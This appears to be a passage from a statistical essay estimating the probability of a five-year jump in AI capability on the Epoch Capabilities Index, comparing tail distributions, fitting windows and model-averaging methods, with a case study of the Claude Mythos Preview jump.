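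| Tail model | Probability, 1968–2007 | 90% interval | Forecast for 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% | 46% |
| Power law, threshold chosen afresh for each sample | 35% | 18–67% | – |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% | 31% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% | 19% |

Clauset and Woodard concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier. They reported each model separately because averaging can hide the uncertainty about the tail. The forecasts in the last column are based on about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, as in 2007. With 400 a year, they fall to between 4% and 12%, and with 10,000 they rise to between 64% and 94%, so the number of attacks mattered more than the choice of tail.

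Under the power law with a fixed threshold, the estimated probability per attack was 2.7 × 10^−5, almost the same as the 2.3 × 10^−5 per record for a five-year ECI jump. The total probabilities over 40 years differ because there were 13,274 attacks in that time, while 40 years at the present pace would bring only about 276 ECI records. The chance of a five-year jump among those records would be about 0.6%.

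There is less reason to expect different tail models to agree for AI than for Clauset and Woodard's attack data. Their estimates stayed within a factor of about three partly because roughly a thousand attacks lay above the threshold, which kept the three fitted curves close together. The target was also only 5.5 times as large as the deadliest remaining attack. The ECI fit uses seven steps and extrapolates to almost 12 times the largest. Its lognormal and power-law estimates happen to agree within a factor of about three at five years but differ by a factor of about 300 at twenty years.

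Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that statisticians who discussed Clauset and Woodard's paper questioned how it modelled extreme events and whether attacks are independent draws from one distribution. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) also criticises predictions of rare events that rest only on previous history. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that attacks can't strictly be independent draws from one distribution, and the assumption affects their results. When they fitted a separate tail for each type of weapon and combined the results, their estimate of the historical probability rose to 56%. AI records may be a similar mixture, with routine updates and new methods each following its own distribution.

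### Upper limits on a single step

A power law gives some probability to steps of any size, even a thousand years of progress. Real quantities have limits, so the tail must end somewhere. Capping steps at ten years of progress would reduce the probability of a ten-year jump to zero, but it would lower the central estimate for a five-year jump by only about 14%, because most jumps of at least five years in a power law are well short of ten.

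A gradual limit can lower the probabilities further. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman list a power law with an exponential cut-off as a separate distribution. A simple version multiplies the tail by e^(−(x − u)/c), where c sets the scale on which the cut-off acts. With c at 20 points, the five-year probability falls from 2.3 × 10^−5 to 7 × 10^−7, and the twenty-year probability from 4.4 × 10^−7 to 3 × 10^−13. For a step of 6 points, near the largest observed, the same cut-off lowers the tail by only 18%. Twelve steps are too few to detect this difference, so an argument for a cut-off has to rest on what is known about AI development.

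A five-year jump would have to come mainly from better algorithms, though more computing power could plausibly contribute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. Over five years, that is a factor of about 1,160, far more than a developer could add between one record and the next.

Algorithms may face the same limit, because the largest algorithmic gains have depended on scale. In the paper's experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an older LSTM network to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the larger models of 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold. Improvements also overlap. The separate gains from the changes tested on small models multiply to a 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM, but together the changes produced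 only a 7.9-fold saving.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. A sudden leap in algorithms would then raise the index in several moderate steps, as developers acquired more compute, instead of in one enormous step. But the paper suggests that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. If so, a shortage of compute might lead them to look for other kinds of improvement, and the limit would be less strict than past data imply.

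The limited difficulty of the benchmarks would also cut off the measured tail, but without making the underlying jump any less likely.

The largest steps could also be more common than a fitted power law implies. The physicist Didier Sornette calls such events dragon-kings. In his view, the largest events in many systems come from mechanisms that don't produce the ordinary ones, such as feedback loops or tipping points. In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, the blogger mattrunchey applies this idea to AI, argues that a curve fitted to current progress can't predict an event with a different cause, and proposes looking for measurable warning signs instead. Until someone identifies those signs in AI data, the idea is a reason to distrust the tail fit, but it provides no probability to replace it.

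## How the baseline trend and fitting window change the odds

Every estimate so far uses a trend of 14.2 points a year to convert years into points, and a noise level estimated from the twelve steps since o1-mini. Both inputs depend on the decision to start the data with the first reasoning models in September 2024. Starting with GPT-4 in March 2023 gives a slower trend, so five years of progress equals fewer points. It also brings in different steps, which changes the noise estimate. The two changes can move the odds in the same direction or offset each other.

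### How the odds scale with the rate of progress

The threshold for a jump is T = J × r, so multiplying the rate r by a factor c has the same effect as multiplying the number of years J by c. The earlier rules for doubling a threshold therefore also apply to any change in the rate, with c in place of 2. Under a power law with tail exponent a, the probability changes by a factor of c^(−a), and a Student-t behaves almost the same way. Under a Gaussian, the number of zeros after the probability's decimal point grows by a factor of about c². Under a lognormal, the threshold moves (ln c)/σ SDs farther out on the logarithmic scale.

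If the true rate is 10% higher than 14.2, a five-year jump becomes about 24% less likely under the central power law, while its probability under the Gaussian falls from 10^−437 to 10^−531. People who accept a heavy tail can therefore disagree a fair amount about the baseline and still get similar estimates. The Gaussian estimate is far more sensitive to the baseline, but it is negligible at any plausible rate.

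### Counting years at the older rate

Epoch AI fits a separate line through ten records set by non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That line rises 6.4 points a year, so five years of progress at that rate would be 32 points instead of 71.

With the noise estimates unchanged, the probability per record becomes about 10^−83 for the Gaussian and 2.9 × 10^−5 for the Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom. The power law gives 2.2 × 10^−4, about ten times its earlier value. The lognormal rises the most among the heavier-tailed distributions, by a factor of 43 to 3.0 × 10^−4, and is now higher than the power law.

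People informally use this combination of an old rate and new noise. Anyone whose sense of a year of AI progress dates from 2023 or early 2024 has the older rate in mind. At that rate, a ten-year jump is 64 points, which is only 4.5 years of progress at the newer rate.

### Fitting the noise to other periods

Taking the rate and the noise from the same period is more consistent. The table compares the main fit with three alternatives, including a single series of every record from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. The power law starts at 2 points, except for the non-reasoning records, where it starts at 1 point because only one step exceeded 2.

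| | Reasoning records (main fit) | Reasoning records, older rate | Non-reasoning records | All records since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate (points a year) | 14.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| Five years (points) | 71 | 32 | 32 | 56 |
| Number of steps | 12 | 12 | 9 | 17 |
| SD of the steps (points) | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.70 | 1.81 |
| Gaussian | 10^−437 | 10^−83 | 10^−418 | 10^−194 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.4 × 10^−6 | 2.9 × 10^−5 | 2.5 × 10^−6 | 8.0 × 10^−6 |
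| Lognormal | 6.9 × 10^−6 | 3.0 × 10^−4 | 2.7 × 10^−8 | 3.4 × 10^−5 |
| Power law | 2.3 × 10^−5 | 2.2 × 10^−4 | 1.7 × 10^−4 | 3.2 × 10^−4 |
| Power law, chance per year | 1 in 6,400 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 1,270 | 1 in 590 |

Refitting everything to the non-reasoning records returns the Gaussian and Student-t estimates almost to their original values, because progress in that period was slower (45% of the newer rate) but the steps were more even by about the same proportion (46% of the newer SD). The largest non-reasoning step, Gemini 1.5 Pro's gain of 2.69 points, equaled 0.42 years of progress at that period's rate, compared with 0.43 years for o1's step in the reasoning series.

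The lognormal estimate falls by a factor of about 250 because the non-reasoning steps have a log SD of only 0.62, compared with 0.87 for the reasoning steps. The power-law estimate instead rises about eightfold because the exponent drops from 2.85 to 2.39. With six steps above the threshold, the lower exponent has a standard error of almost 1, so it is no real evidence that the tail was heavier before 2025.

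The rate for the full series also depends on how the forecaster measures it. The best score rose by 36.29 points in 3.24 years, or 11.2 points a year. A least-squares line through the same 18 records rises 13.6 points a year, because it gives each record equal weight and 13 of them come from the faster period. Using the steeper rate lowers the Gaussian estimate from 10^−194 to 10^−291 and the power-law estimate from 3.2 to 2.1 in 10,000.

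Estimates vary more when the fitting window is shorter. A line fitted to the first seven reasoning records, up to GPT-5 Pro, rises 12.7 points a year, while one fitted to the last seven, starting with GPT-5 Pro, rises 18.3. The later steps are also more even, with an SD of 0.92 points instead of 2.08. Switching from the earlier records to the later ones changes the Gaussian estimate from 10^−189 to 10^−2043 and the lognormal estimate from 5 × 10^−4 to 4 × 10^−13. Six steps are too few to fit a trustworthy distribution, but a forecaster who uses only the latest data comes close to relying on such a fit.

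The later half also shows a problem with measuring jumps in years. When progress speeds up, each year is worth more points, so a five-year jump requires a larger point gain. Faster AI progress can therefore lower the estimated odds of a multi-year jump, even though large point gains have not become rarer.

### Noise in one window, a new trend in another

Much of the difference between the main fit and the full series comes from one step, o1-mini's gain of 6.64 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the full series, it is the largest of 17 steps and counts as noise. Splitting the models into reasoning and non-reasoning series removes the step, because the two models are then in different series. It appears only as a gap of 4.7 points between the two fitted lines on o1-mini's release date.

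Taking the noise from all 17 steps while keeping the rate at 14.2 points a year raises the power-law estimate from 2.3 × 10^−5 to 1.9 × 10^−4. Lowering the rate to 11.2 as well raises it only a little further, to 3.2 × 10^−4. For the Gaussian, the change in noise moves the estimate to 10^−315 and the change in rate moves it to 10^−194, so the two changes matter about equally.

The size of the step in years depends even more on the window. The step equals a bit under half a year of progress at 14.2 points a year, and slightly over a year at 6.4. A forecaster in September 2024 could not have used either rate because both depend on later models. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record had risen by 3.81 points in 464 days, or about 3.0 points a year. At that rate, o1-mini was a 2.2-year jump.

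That forecaster would also have had only four steps from which to estimate the noise, with an average of 0.95 points and an SD of 0.42. A Gaussian with those values gives a step of at least 6.64 points a probability of about 3 × 10^−41. Allowing for the uncertainty in an SD estimated from four steps raises this to about 6 × 10^−4. These figures use scores from September 2026, and o1-mini's own score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 132.97 to 138.02. Even so, the example shows that fitting a Gaussian to a short, calm window can make the next record look almost impossible, as it would have done for o1-mini.

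One surprising model isn't enough to establish a new trend. o1-mini's score of 136.64 was high but still inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the non-reasoning frontier, which reached almost 138 points when the model appeared. Three months later, o1 scored 142.67, well above an upper limit of about 139. The case for a break grew stronger as later reasoning models followed the steeper trend.

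A trend break can eventually matter more than the jump that comes with it. By 9 June 2026, the older line would have reached 143.7 points, while the reasoning line reached 161.95. Of the 18.2-point difference, 4.7 points come from the initial gap and 13.5 from the steeper slope. Forecasters who extrapolated the older line would have been wrong by 2.8 years of progress at the older rate, although no single step was larger than 6.64 points.

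The recent rate is the better guide to how much progress a year now brings, but the recent window begins just after a break and so contains none. Nothing suggests that reasoning models will be the last break, and the longer series includes one. This is an argument for taking the rate from the recent window and the noise from the longer series. With that combination, the power law gives a five-year jump a probability of 1.9 × 10^−4 per record and the lognormal gives 1.1 × 10^−5.

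### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The choice between one trend and two is also a statistical question, which Epoch AI examined in April 2026 using four measures of capability. The first was the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. The second was the logarithm of METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate. The third was an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, using a model much like the ECI's. The fourth was a similar index for WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no external tools.

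Epoch AI fitted eight curves of capability over time to each measure. One of these, the "power curve", describes how capability grows and is unrelated to a power-law tail.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | A single line, or one with a breakpoint | Changes at most once |
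| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power curve | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted all later points, then added one more observation and repeated. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI measured the typical error for the next point and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months after each cutoff. It chose the six-month error in advance as its main criterion.

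With so few models, one data point can change how the curves rank. Epoch AI therefore repeated the comparison with some observations left out. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check rather than a formal test.

Three of the four measures, all but WeirdML, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best predictor was the reasoning split, which gave reasoning models a one-off jump and a trend about two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

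For WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions, and notes that the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) works well. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. If so, a forecaster would need a lower baseline for those tasks, and five years of progress would be a smaller jump.

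The study is good evidence for using the steeper line to forecast the ECI a few months ahead. It is weaker evidence about why the slope changed, because developers began using more computing power at answer time, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months. The split also relies on hindsight, since nobody fitting a curve to the ECI in mid-2024 could have known that reasoning models would need a separate line.

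In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the break differently. It found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October. The April date may be a side effect of fitting a trend that can change slope but can't jump. The separate lines in the September 2026 data cross around February 2024 when extended backwards. A continuous trend that has to pass near both sets of points will therefore change slope well before September 2024, even if nothing unusual happened that spring.

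### Five years on a curved trend

On a straight line, five years of progress is the same number of points whenever it starts. On a curve, the forecaster has to choose which five years to count. If the trend is exponential and currently rises by r points a year, with the rate growing by a factor of e^c each year, then

next J years = r(e^(cJ) − 1)/c, and last J years = r(1 − e^(−cJ))/c.

If r is 14.2 and c is 0.2, progress speeds up by about 22% a year. The next five years would then bring 122 points of progress, compared with only 45 in the last five. In the central power law, a 45-point step has a probability of 8.3 × 10^−5, and a 122-point step has a probability of 4.8 × 10^−6, which is 17 times smaller.

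The same ambiguity affects the real data, even with straight-line trends, because the slope changed. If the best ECI score was already rising at 6.4 points a year shortly before GPT-4, progress over the five years to June 2026 was about 48 points. Under the central power law, a step of that size has a probability of 7.0 × 10^−5, three times the probability of a 71-point step.

Both ways of counting are valid. A forecaster needs to count the progress that rivals would otherwise make over the next few years to find out how far one developer would pull ahead. Counting past years makes more sense for judging how unusual a step is by historical standards. The hyperbolic curve is an extreme case for counting future years, because if it reaches infinity at a time t₀ less than five years away, the next five years contain infinite progress and no finite step can be a five-year jump.

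A curved trend also affects the noise, because it can bend upwards to pass close to a large recent gain that would count as noise around a straight line. A more flexible curve leaves fewer large deviations from the trend, so a future jump appears rarer.

### The Claude Mythos Preview jump

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that appeared to be well above the company's trend. Anthropic then had to ask whether this was a jump or the start of faster progress. The model's system card, a document on its capabilities and risks, introduced the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The AECI combines results from about 300 models on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

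Anthropic split its series of record models at a breakpoint, fitted a line on each side and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three breakpoints, at the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. According to the blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28, with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6.

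A slope that covers only a few months can't distinguish a jump from a trend break. If the underlying rate stays at r and one model adds a one-off gain of h points, the slope over a period Δ that includes the gain is about

r + h/Δ.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 later that month, it fitted a line of 13.6 points a year to its earlier record models and put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. Mythos Preview came 134 days after Opus 4.5 and 61 days after Opus 4.6, so a one-off gain of 5.8 points, with the trend unchanged, would produce slopes of about 29 and 48 points a year. The first matches the slope after Opus 4.5, and the second explains most of the increase after Opus 4.6. A single jump of about five months' progress would therefore produce roughly the large ratios Anthropic found, without any lasting acceleration.

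Later models allow a better test, because new records should stay about the same distance above the old line after a one-off jump but move further above it if the trend has become steeper. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview. In its system card, Anthropic interpreted this as a single upward shift in the old trend, and as inconsistent with gains that compound from model to model.

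The next scores were similar. In July, Anthropic reported 162.1 points for Claude Opus 5 and 161.3 for Mythos 5, a difference well within the error. It saw no further change in slope but called the evidence inconclusive. Claude Mythos 5.1 later scored 161.98, which Anthropic described as roughly on the trend seen since Mythos Preview.

Not every model kept the gain. Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above the old line. Anthropic used a smaller set of 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 155.5, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size, and partly to a probable longer delay before its evaluation. If so, the jump came from a decision to build a bigger model, and smaller models did not immediately benefit.

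The size of the jump is also in doubt. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and said that a different reasonable selection could strengthen or weaken the result. In its June analysis, the 95% interval for the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview ran from 156.19 to 162.84, which is wider than the jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones. It also mentions Ramez Naam's rescaling to public ECI scores, which made the jump look less impressive, but notes that at least one score in his graph doesn't match the public figure.

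The post's own extrapolation shows how easily treating a jump as a slope can mislead. Using the fastest slope, the post estimated that Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of 87 hours. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for an early version, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's estimate is rough because it had only five tasks of 16 hours or more, but even the top of its interval is well below 87 hours.

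Some outside evidence supports a real jump, at least in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on an index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead on the same index.

Much of the jump disappears on the public ECI because the baseline includes other developers. Claude Fable 5, the general release of the model behind Mythos 5, scored 162.48, only 0.5 points above Epoch AI's line for reasoning records. Anthropic's previous public models were below that line, Opus 4.6 by 2.2 points and Opus 4.8 by 3.8. Fable 5 scored 4.75 points more than Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, but only 0.77 points more than the existing record, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. At 14.2 points a year, that is a four-month jump for Anthropic but a three-week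 step for the whole field.

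## Whether the data can show which tail is right

Changing the tail moves the probability of a five-year jump from 10^−437 to around 10^−5, a much larger effect than changing the baseline, which usually moves the heavy-tailed estimates by a factor of ten or a hundred. Twelve steps are too few to show which tail is right, because curves that fit them almost equally well give completely different odds of a 71-point step.

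### Likelihood on the twelve steps

The likelihood of a distribution is the probability density it gives to the observed data. If the steps are independent, it is the product of the densities at each step, and its logarithm is a sum:

ln L = ln f(x₁) + ln f(x₂) + … + ln f(xₙ).

Dividing one distribution's likelihood by another's gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the first one predicts the data. For a fitted Gaussian, the sum simplifies to

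ln L = −(n/2) × (ln(2πs²) + 1),

where s² is the average squared distance from the mean. For the twelve steps, s² is 2.17 and ln L is −21.67. The lognormal uses the same formula on the logarithms of the steps, where s² is 0.69, and then subtracts the sum of those logarithms, 5.83. The result is −20.64. The difference is 1.03, and e^1.03 is 2.8, so the lognormal fits 2.8 times better than the Gaussian.

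That is weak evidence. For comparison, two heads in a row favour a two-headed coin over a fair one by a factor of 4. Yet the two distributions' probabilities for a five-year jump, 6.9 × 10^−6 and 10^−437, differ by more than 430 orders of magnitude. Almost all of the lognormal's advantage comes from one of the twelve steps, o1's, which is 2.7 times more probable under the lognormal.

The next table adds three more curves. The last is a Gaussian that allows only positive steps, refitted with that restriction.

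| Distribution | Likelihood relative to the Gaussian | Probability of a five-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 10^−437 |
| Exponential | 1.6 | 5 × 10^−15 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.0 | 3 × 10^−6 |
| Lognormal | 2.8 | 6.9 × 10^−6 |
| Gaussian, positive steps only | 4.8 | 10^−246 |

The restricted Gaussian fits best, so the ordinary Gaussian scores poorly because it assigns probability to negative steps, not because its upper tail is thin. A forecaster who picked the best fit would conclude that a five-year jump is practically impossible, while one who had compared only the ordinary Gaussian and the lognormal would put the odds at about 7 in a million.

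Comparing only the upper tails doesn't settle the matter either. For the seven steps above 2 points, the fitted power law has an exponent a of 2.85, and the logarithms of the steps' ratios to the threshold add up to 2.458. Its log-likelihood is

7 × ln(2.85/2) − 3.85 × 2.458 = −6.99.

An exponential tail depends only on the average excess over the threshold, which is 1.03 points. Its log-likelihood is

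−7 × (ln 1.03 + 1) = −7.22.

The power law therefore fits better by a factor of e^0.23, or about 1.3. It gives a five-year jump a probability of 2.3 × 10^−5, while the exponential tail gives 6 × 10^−30. Without o1's step, the exponential tail fits better by a factor of 1.5.

The likelihood depends only on each curve's height at the observed steps, the largest of which is 6.03 points. Two curves can nearly agree up to that size and still differ enormously at 71 points.

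### The procedure of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman

Clauset and colleagues designed a procedure for testing whether data follow a power law. It has three stages:

1. Estimate the threshold and the exponent, choosing the threshold with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between data and curve.
2. Check whether the power law is plausible at all. Generate many artificial datasets that follow the fitted power law above the threshold and resample the real data below it. Refit each one from scratch and measure its distance from its own best fit. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets that fit worse than the real one. If it is 0.1 or less, reject the power law.
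3. Compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal, using likelihood ratios. A test by the economist Quang Vuong estimates how much the log-likelihood ratio would vary by chance, from how much it varies between data points. If the ratio is small compared with that variation, the test favours neither distribution.

Passing the second stage doesn't show that the power law is right. Clauset and colleagues simulated data from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution. With 100 observations or fewer, the average p-value was above 0.1 for all three, so the test typically couldn't reject the power law even when it was false.

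They then applied the procedure to 24 real datasets that earlier researchers had thought might follow power laws, including city populations, earthquakes and book sales. The power law was plausible for 17 of them. It was an excellent fit with no credible competitor only for word frequencies in *Moby Dick*. The likelihood-ratio test ruled out the lognormal for just one dataset, the sizes of files sent over the web, and the power law fitted that one badly too. They concluded that telling a lognormal from a power law is extremely difficult without a very large dataset.

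Vuong's test gives a p-value of about 0.62 when comparing the lognormal with the ordinary Gaussian on the twelve ECI steps. It gives about 0.63 when comparing the power law with the exponential on the seven largest steps. Both values are far above 0.1, but the test assumes large samples, so it is only a rough guide here.

Clauset and colleagues argue that even when two curves fit the data equally well, the choice between them matters for anyone extrapolating to rare events such as major earthquakes, because the two can lead to very different predictions.

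### How many steps would be enough

The number of observations needed depends on which distributions a forecaster wants to tell apart. The ECI data have seven observations, while Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 to estimate an exponent reliably when the threshold is known, and about 1,000 above the threshold when it also has to be estimated.

Separating a power law from an exponential tail is one of the easier cases. If the true exponent is a, each new step above the threshold adds on average

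ln(a/(a − 1)) − 1/a

to the log-likelihood ratio between the power law and the best exponential. With an exponent of 2.85, this is 0.081 per step. A ratio of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or 3.0, which means about 37 steps. The index has produced about four steps above 2 points a year, so this would take roughly nine years. It could easily take longer, because much of the evidence comes from rare large steps.

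Separating a power law from a lognormal takes far more data. In the study by Clauset and colleagues, neither 547 terrorist attacks above the threshold nor 3,455 highly cited scientific papers were enough. At four large steps a year, the index would take more than eight centuries to produce as many observations as the citation data.

### Taleb's argument about quiet samples

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, argues that a record without extreme events is poor evidence of a thin tail. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* he calls this the masquerade problem. A heavy-tailed process can produce a long run of ordinary values, so no number of them can prove that a tail is thin. A single enormous value can rule out a thin tail, because a thin-tailed process practically never produces one. His example is the Argentine stock market, where a single day's fall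 in August 2019 made the estimated tail much heavier.

The ECI steps show the same asymmetry. If the next step were 71 points, the estimated exponent would fall from 2.85 to 1.33. Raising it to 2.5 would then take about 58 more ordinary large steps, or about 14 years of them.

Heavy tails also make averages unreliable. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calculated how many observations from other distributions give an average as stable as that of 30 Gaussian observations. It takes 120 from a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and 543 from a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3. By the same approximation, twelve steps from that Pareto distribution determine the average only about as well as four Gaussian steps.

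Taleb's sample sizes are for estimating the average, and the exponent of a power law is much easier to estimate. An appendix to his *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* shows that the exponent doesn't need a large sample once one assumes a power law. When Clauset and Woodard tested their method on artificial power-law data with about 100 events, its estimates of a rare event's probability were only a few per cent off, on average. But both results assume that the data follow a power law, which is what is in doubt.

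Small departures from that assumption can make the estimates much less reliable. Cui, Rohe and Zhang simulated datasets of 1,000 values in their *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* and checked how often Clauset and Woodard's 90% intervals contained the true probability. The share was close to 90% or higher in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% in the other two. One of those two used a distribution that becomes a power law only far out in the tail, and there the method tended to estimate too heavy a tail.

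A sample with no five-year jumps can still rule out very high odds of one. If the chance of such a jump were above 22% per record, the chance of seeing none in twelve records would be less than 5%. The 22% bound assumes nothing about the shape of the tail, but it is about 10,000 times the central power-law estimate.

Taleb also allows an exception for processes that people understand very well. To use it for AI, someone would have to argue from how developers build models, for example by showing a firm limit on how much one release can gain, rather than from past steps.

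*How Much Data Do You Need?* is less convincing when it suggests that it makes little practical difference whether wealth is lognormal or Pareto, because a lognormal with a high log SD behaves much like a power law. For the ECI, the choice between the two changes the probability of a twenty-year jump by a factor of about 300.

### Where more data could come from

Farmer and Lafond faced a similar shortage, with only 15 or 20 cost data points for many of their 53 technologies, so they pooled the data. To use their data for the ECI, a forecaster would have to assume that benchmark scores follow the same random process as technology costs, apart from the trend and the noise level.

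Pooling can also make tails look heavier than they are. Forecasters combine technologies with different noise levels by dividing each change by that technology's SD. If the SD is estimated from only five earlier changes, the result follows a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom even when every shock is Gaussian. A forecaster has to correct for this effect before concluding anything about the shocks themselves.

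Another option is to pool several measures of AI capability, such as the ECI, METR's time horizon and indexes for single subjects. This assumes that their steps have the same shape after rescaling. It also adds less information than it seems to, because the same models set the records on many measures. If k measures have a correlation of ρ with one another, they contain about as much information about an average as

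k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Four measures with a correlation of 0.8 count as only 1.2, so twelve steps on each would be worth about 14 independent steps instead of 48.

A forecaster could also use every model release, not just those that set records. Epoch AI's September table has many more releases than records, but the scatter among all releases mostly reflects which models developers chose to build. On 7 August 2025, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5 at 150.00 points, GPT-5 mini at 145.91 and GPT-5 nano at 141.11. These scores differ because the models differ in size and cost, not because progress was irregular.

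A better version counts each developer's improvements on its own best reasoning model. This gives 22 steps for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 13 of them above 2 points. The largest is 8.44 points, from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A power law fitted to those 13 steps has an exponent of 1.45 and gives a five-year jump a probability of 3 × 10^−3 per step, over 100 times the earlier figure. But an exponential tail fits the same steps seven times better and gives the jump a probability of about 10^−13.

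Nearly doubling the number of steps has therefore reversed the ranking of the two curves, but their estimates are still far apart. The 22 steps also aren't independent, because developers learn from one another and some gains come from a developer catching up with a rival. In an extreme case, Meta's Muse Spark scored 19.5 points more than Llama 4 Maverick, the company's previous best in the table, but it came a year later and was still below the record. Treating that gain as a breakthrough would make the frontier's tail look much heavier than it is.

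### Averaging over the tails

If the data can't choose between distributions, a forecaster can give each one a weight and average their probabilities:

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₖPₖ,

where the weights add up to 1. For very large jumps, the heaviest tail usually dominates even with a small weight, as it did in the earlier mixture of a Gaussian and a Student-t. With 1% on the fitted power law and 99% on the Gaussian, the total is 0.01 × 2.3 × 10^−5, or 2.3 × 10^−7 per record, and it would be the same if the Gaussian's answer were exactly zero.

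The heaviest tail's share of the estimated probability depends on the size of the jump and on the other tail in the mix. If the lognormal gets 99% of the weight and the power law gets 1%, almost all of the probability of a five-year jump comes from the lognormal. For a twenty-year jump, about three quarters comes from the power law, because the lognormal falls faster.

The power law's exponent is uncertain, as well as its weight. Averaging over the possible exponents raised the power law's five-year probability to 1.1 × 10^−3. A 1% weight then contributes 1.1 × 10^−5 per record, about 50 times more than with the central exponent. *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012) takes this reasoning to its limit and advises treating any variable that could follow a power law as if it did, with the lowest possible exponent. That is fair for the most distant part of the tail, but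 it goes too far for a five-year jump, where the lowest exponents matter only in proportion to their weight.

To estimate the odds of a jump, forecasters also need to average the models' probabilities rather than their step sizes. *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard* (2017) combines four models of storm surges by averaging return levels, the heights that the sea exceeds on average once in a given number of years. Averaging sizes like these gives the heavy tail much less influence than averaging probabilities does. Under the Gaussian, one ECI step in a million exceeds about 9.5 points, while under the power law one in a million exceeds 212. With 99% weight on the Gaussian and 1% on the power law, the average of those sizes is 11.5 points. Averaging the probabilities with the same weights puts the one-in-a-million step at 42 points.

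### Where the weights can come from

Bayesian model averaging, the usual method, weights each model in proportion to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over all the parameter values the model allows. Because of this averaging, a model doesn't get a high weight just because one choice of parameters happens to fit well. *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (2026) also uses two methods that leave out one data point at a time and score how well each model predicts it from the rest. One of these, stacking, chooses the combination of models that predicts best and is designed to work even if none of the models is true.

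Three ways of measuring the evidence in the twelve steps give somewhat different results. The marginal likelihood, with standard uninformative priors for the parameters, favours the lognormal over the ordinary Gaussian by a factor of 1.6, and the maximum likelihood favours it by 2.8. Leaving out one step at a time gives a factor of 8.5, because a Gaussian fitted to the other eleven steps predicts o1's step badly. If the two distributions start out equally probable, these factors give the lognormal a weight of 61%, 74% and 89% respectively. The fitted lognormal's five-year probability is 6.9 × 10^−6, and the weighted average of the two distributions' probabilities is between 4 and 6 in a million in all three cases.

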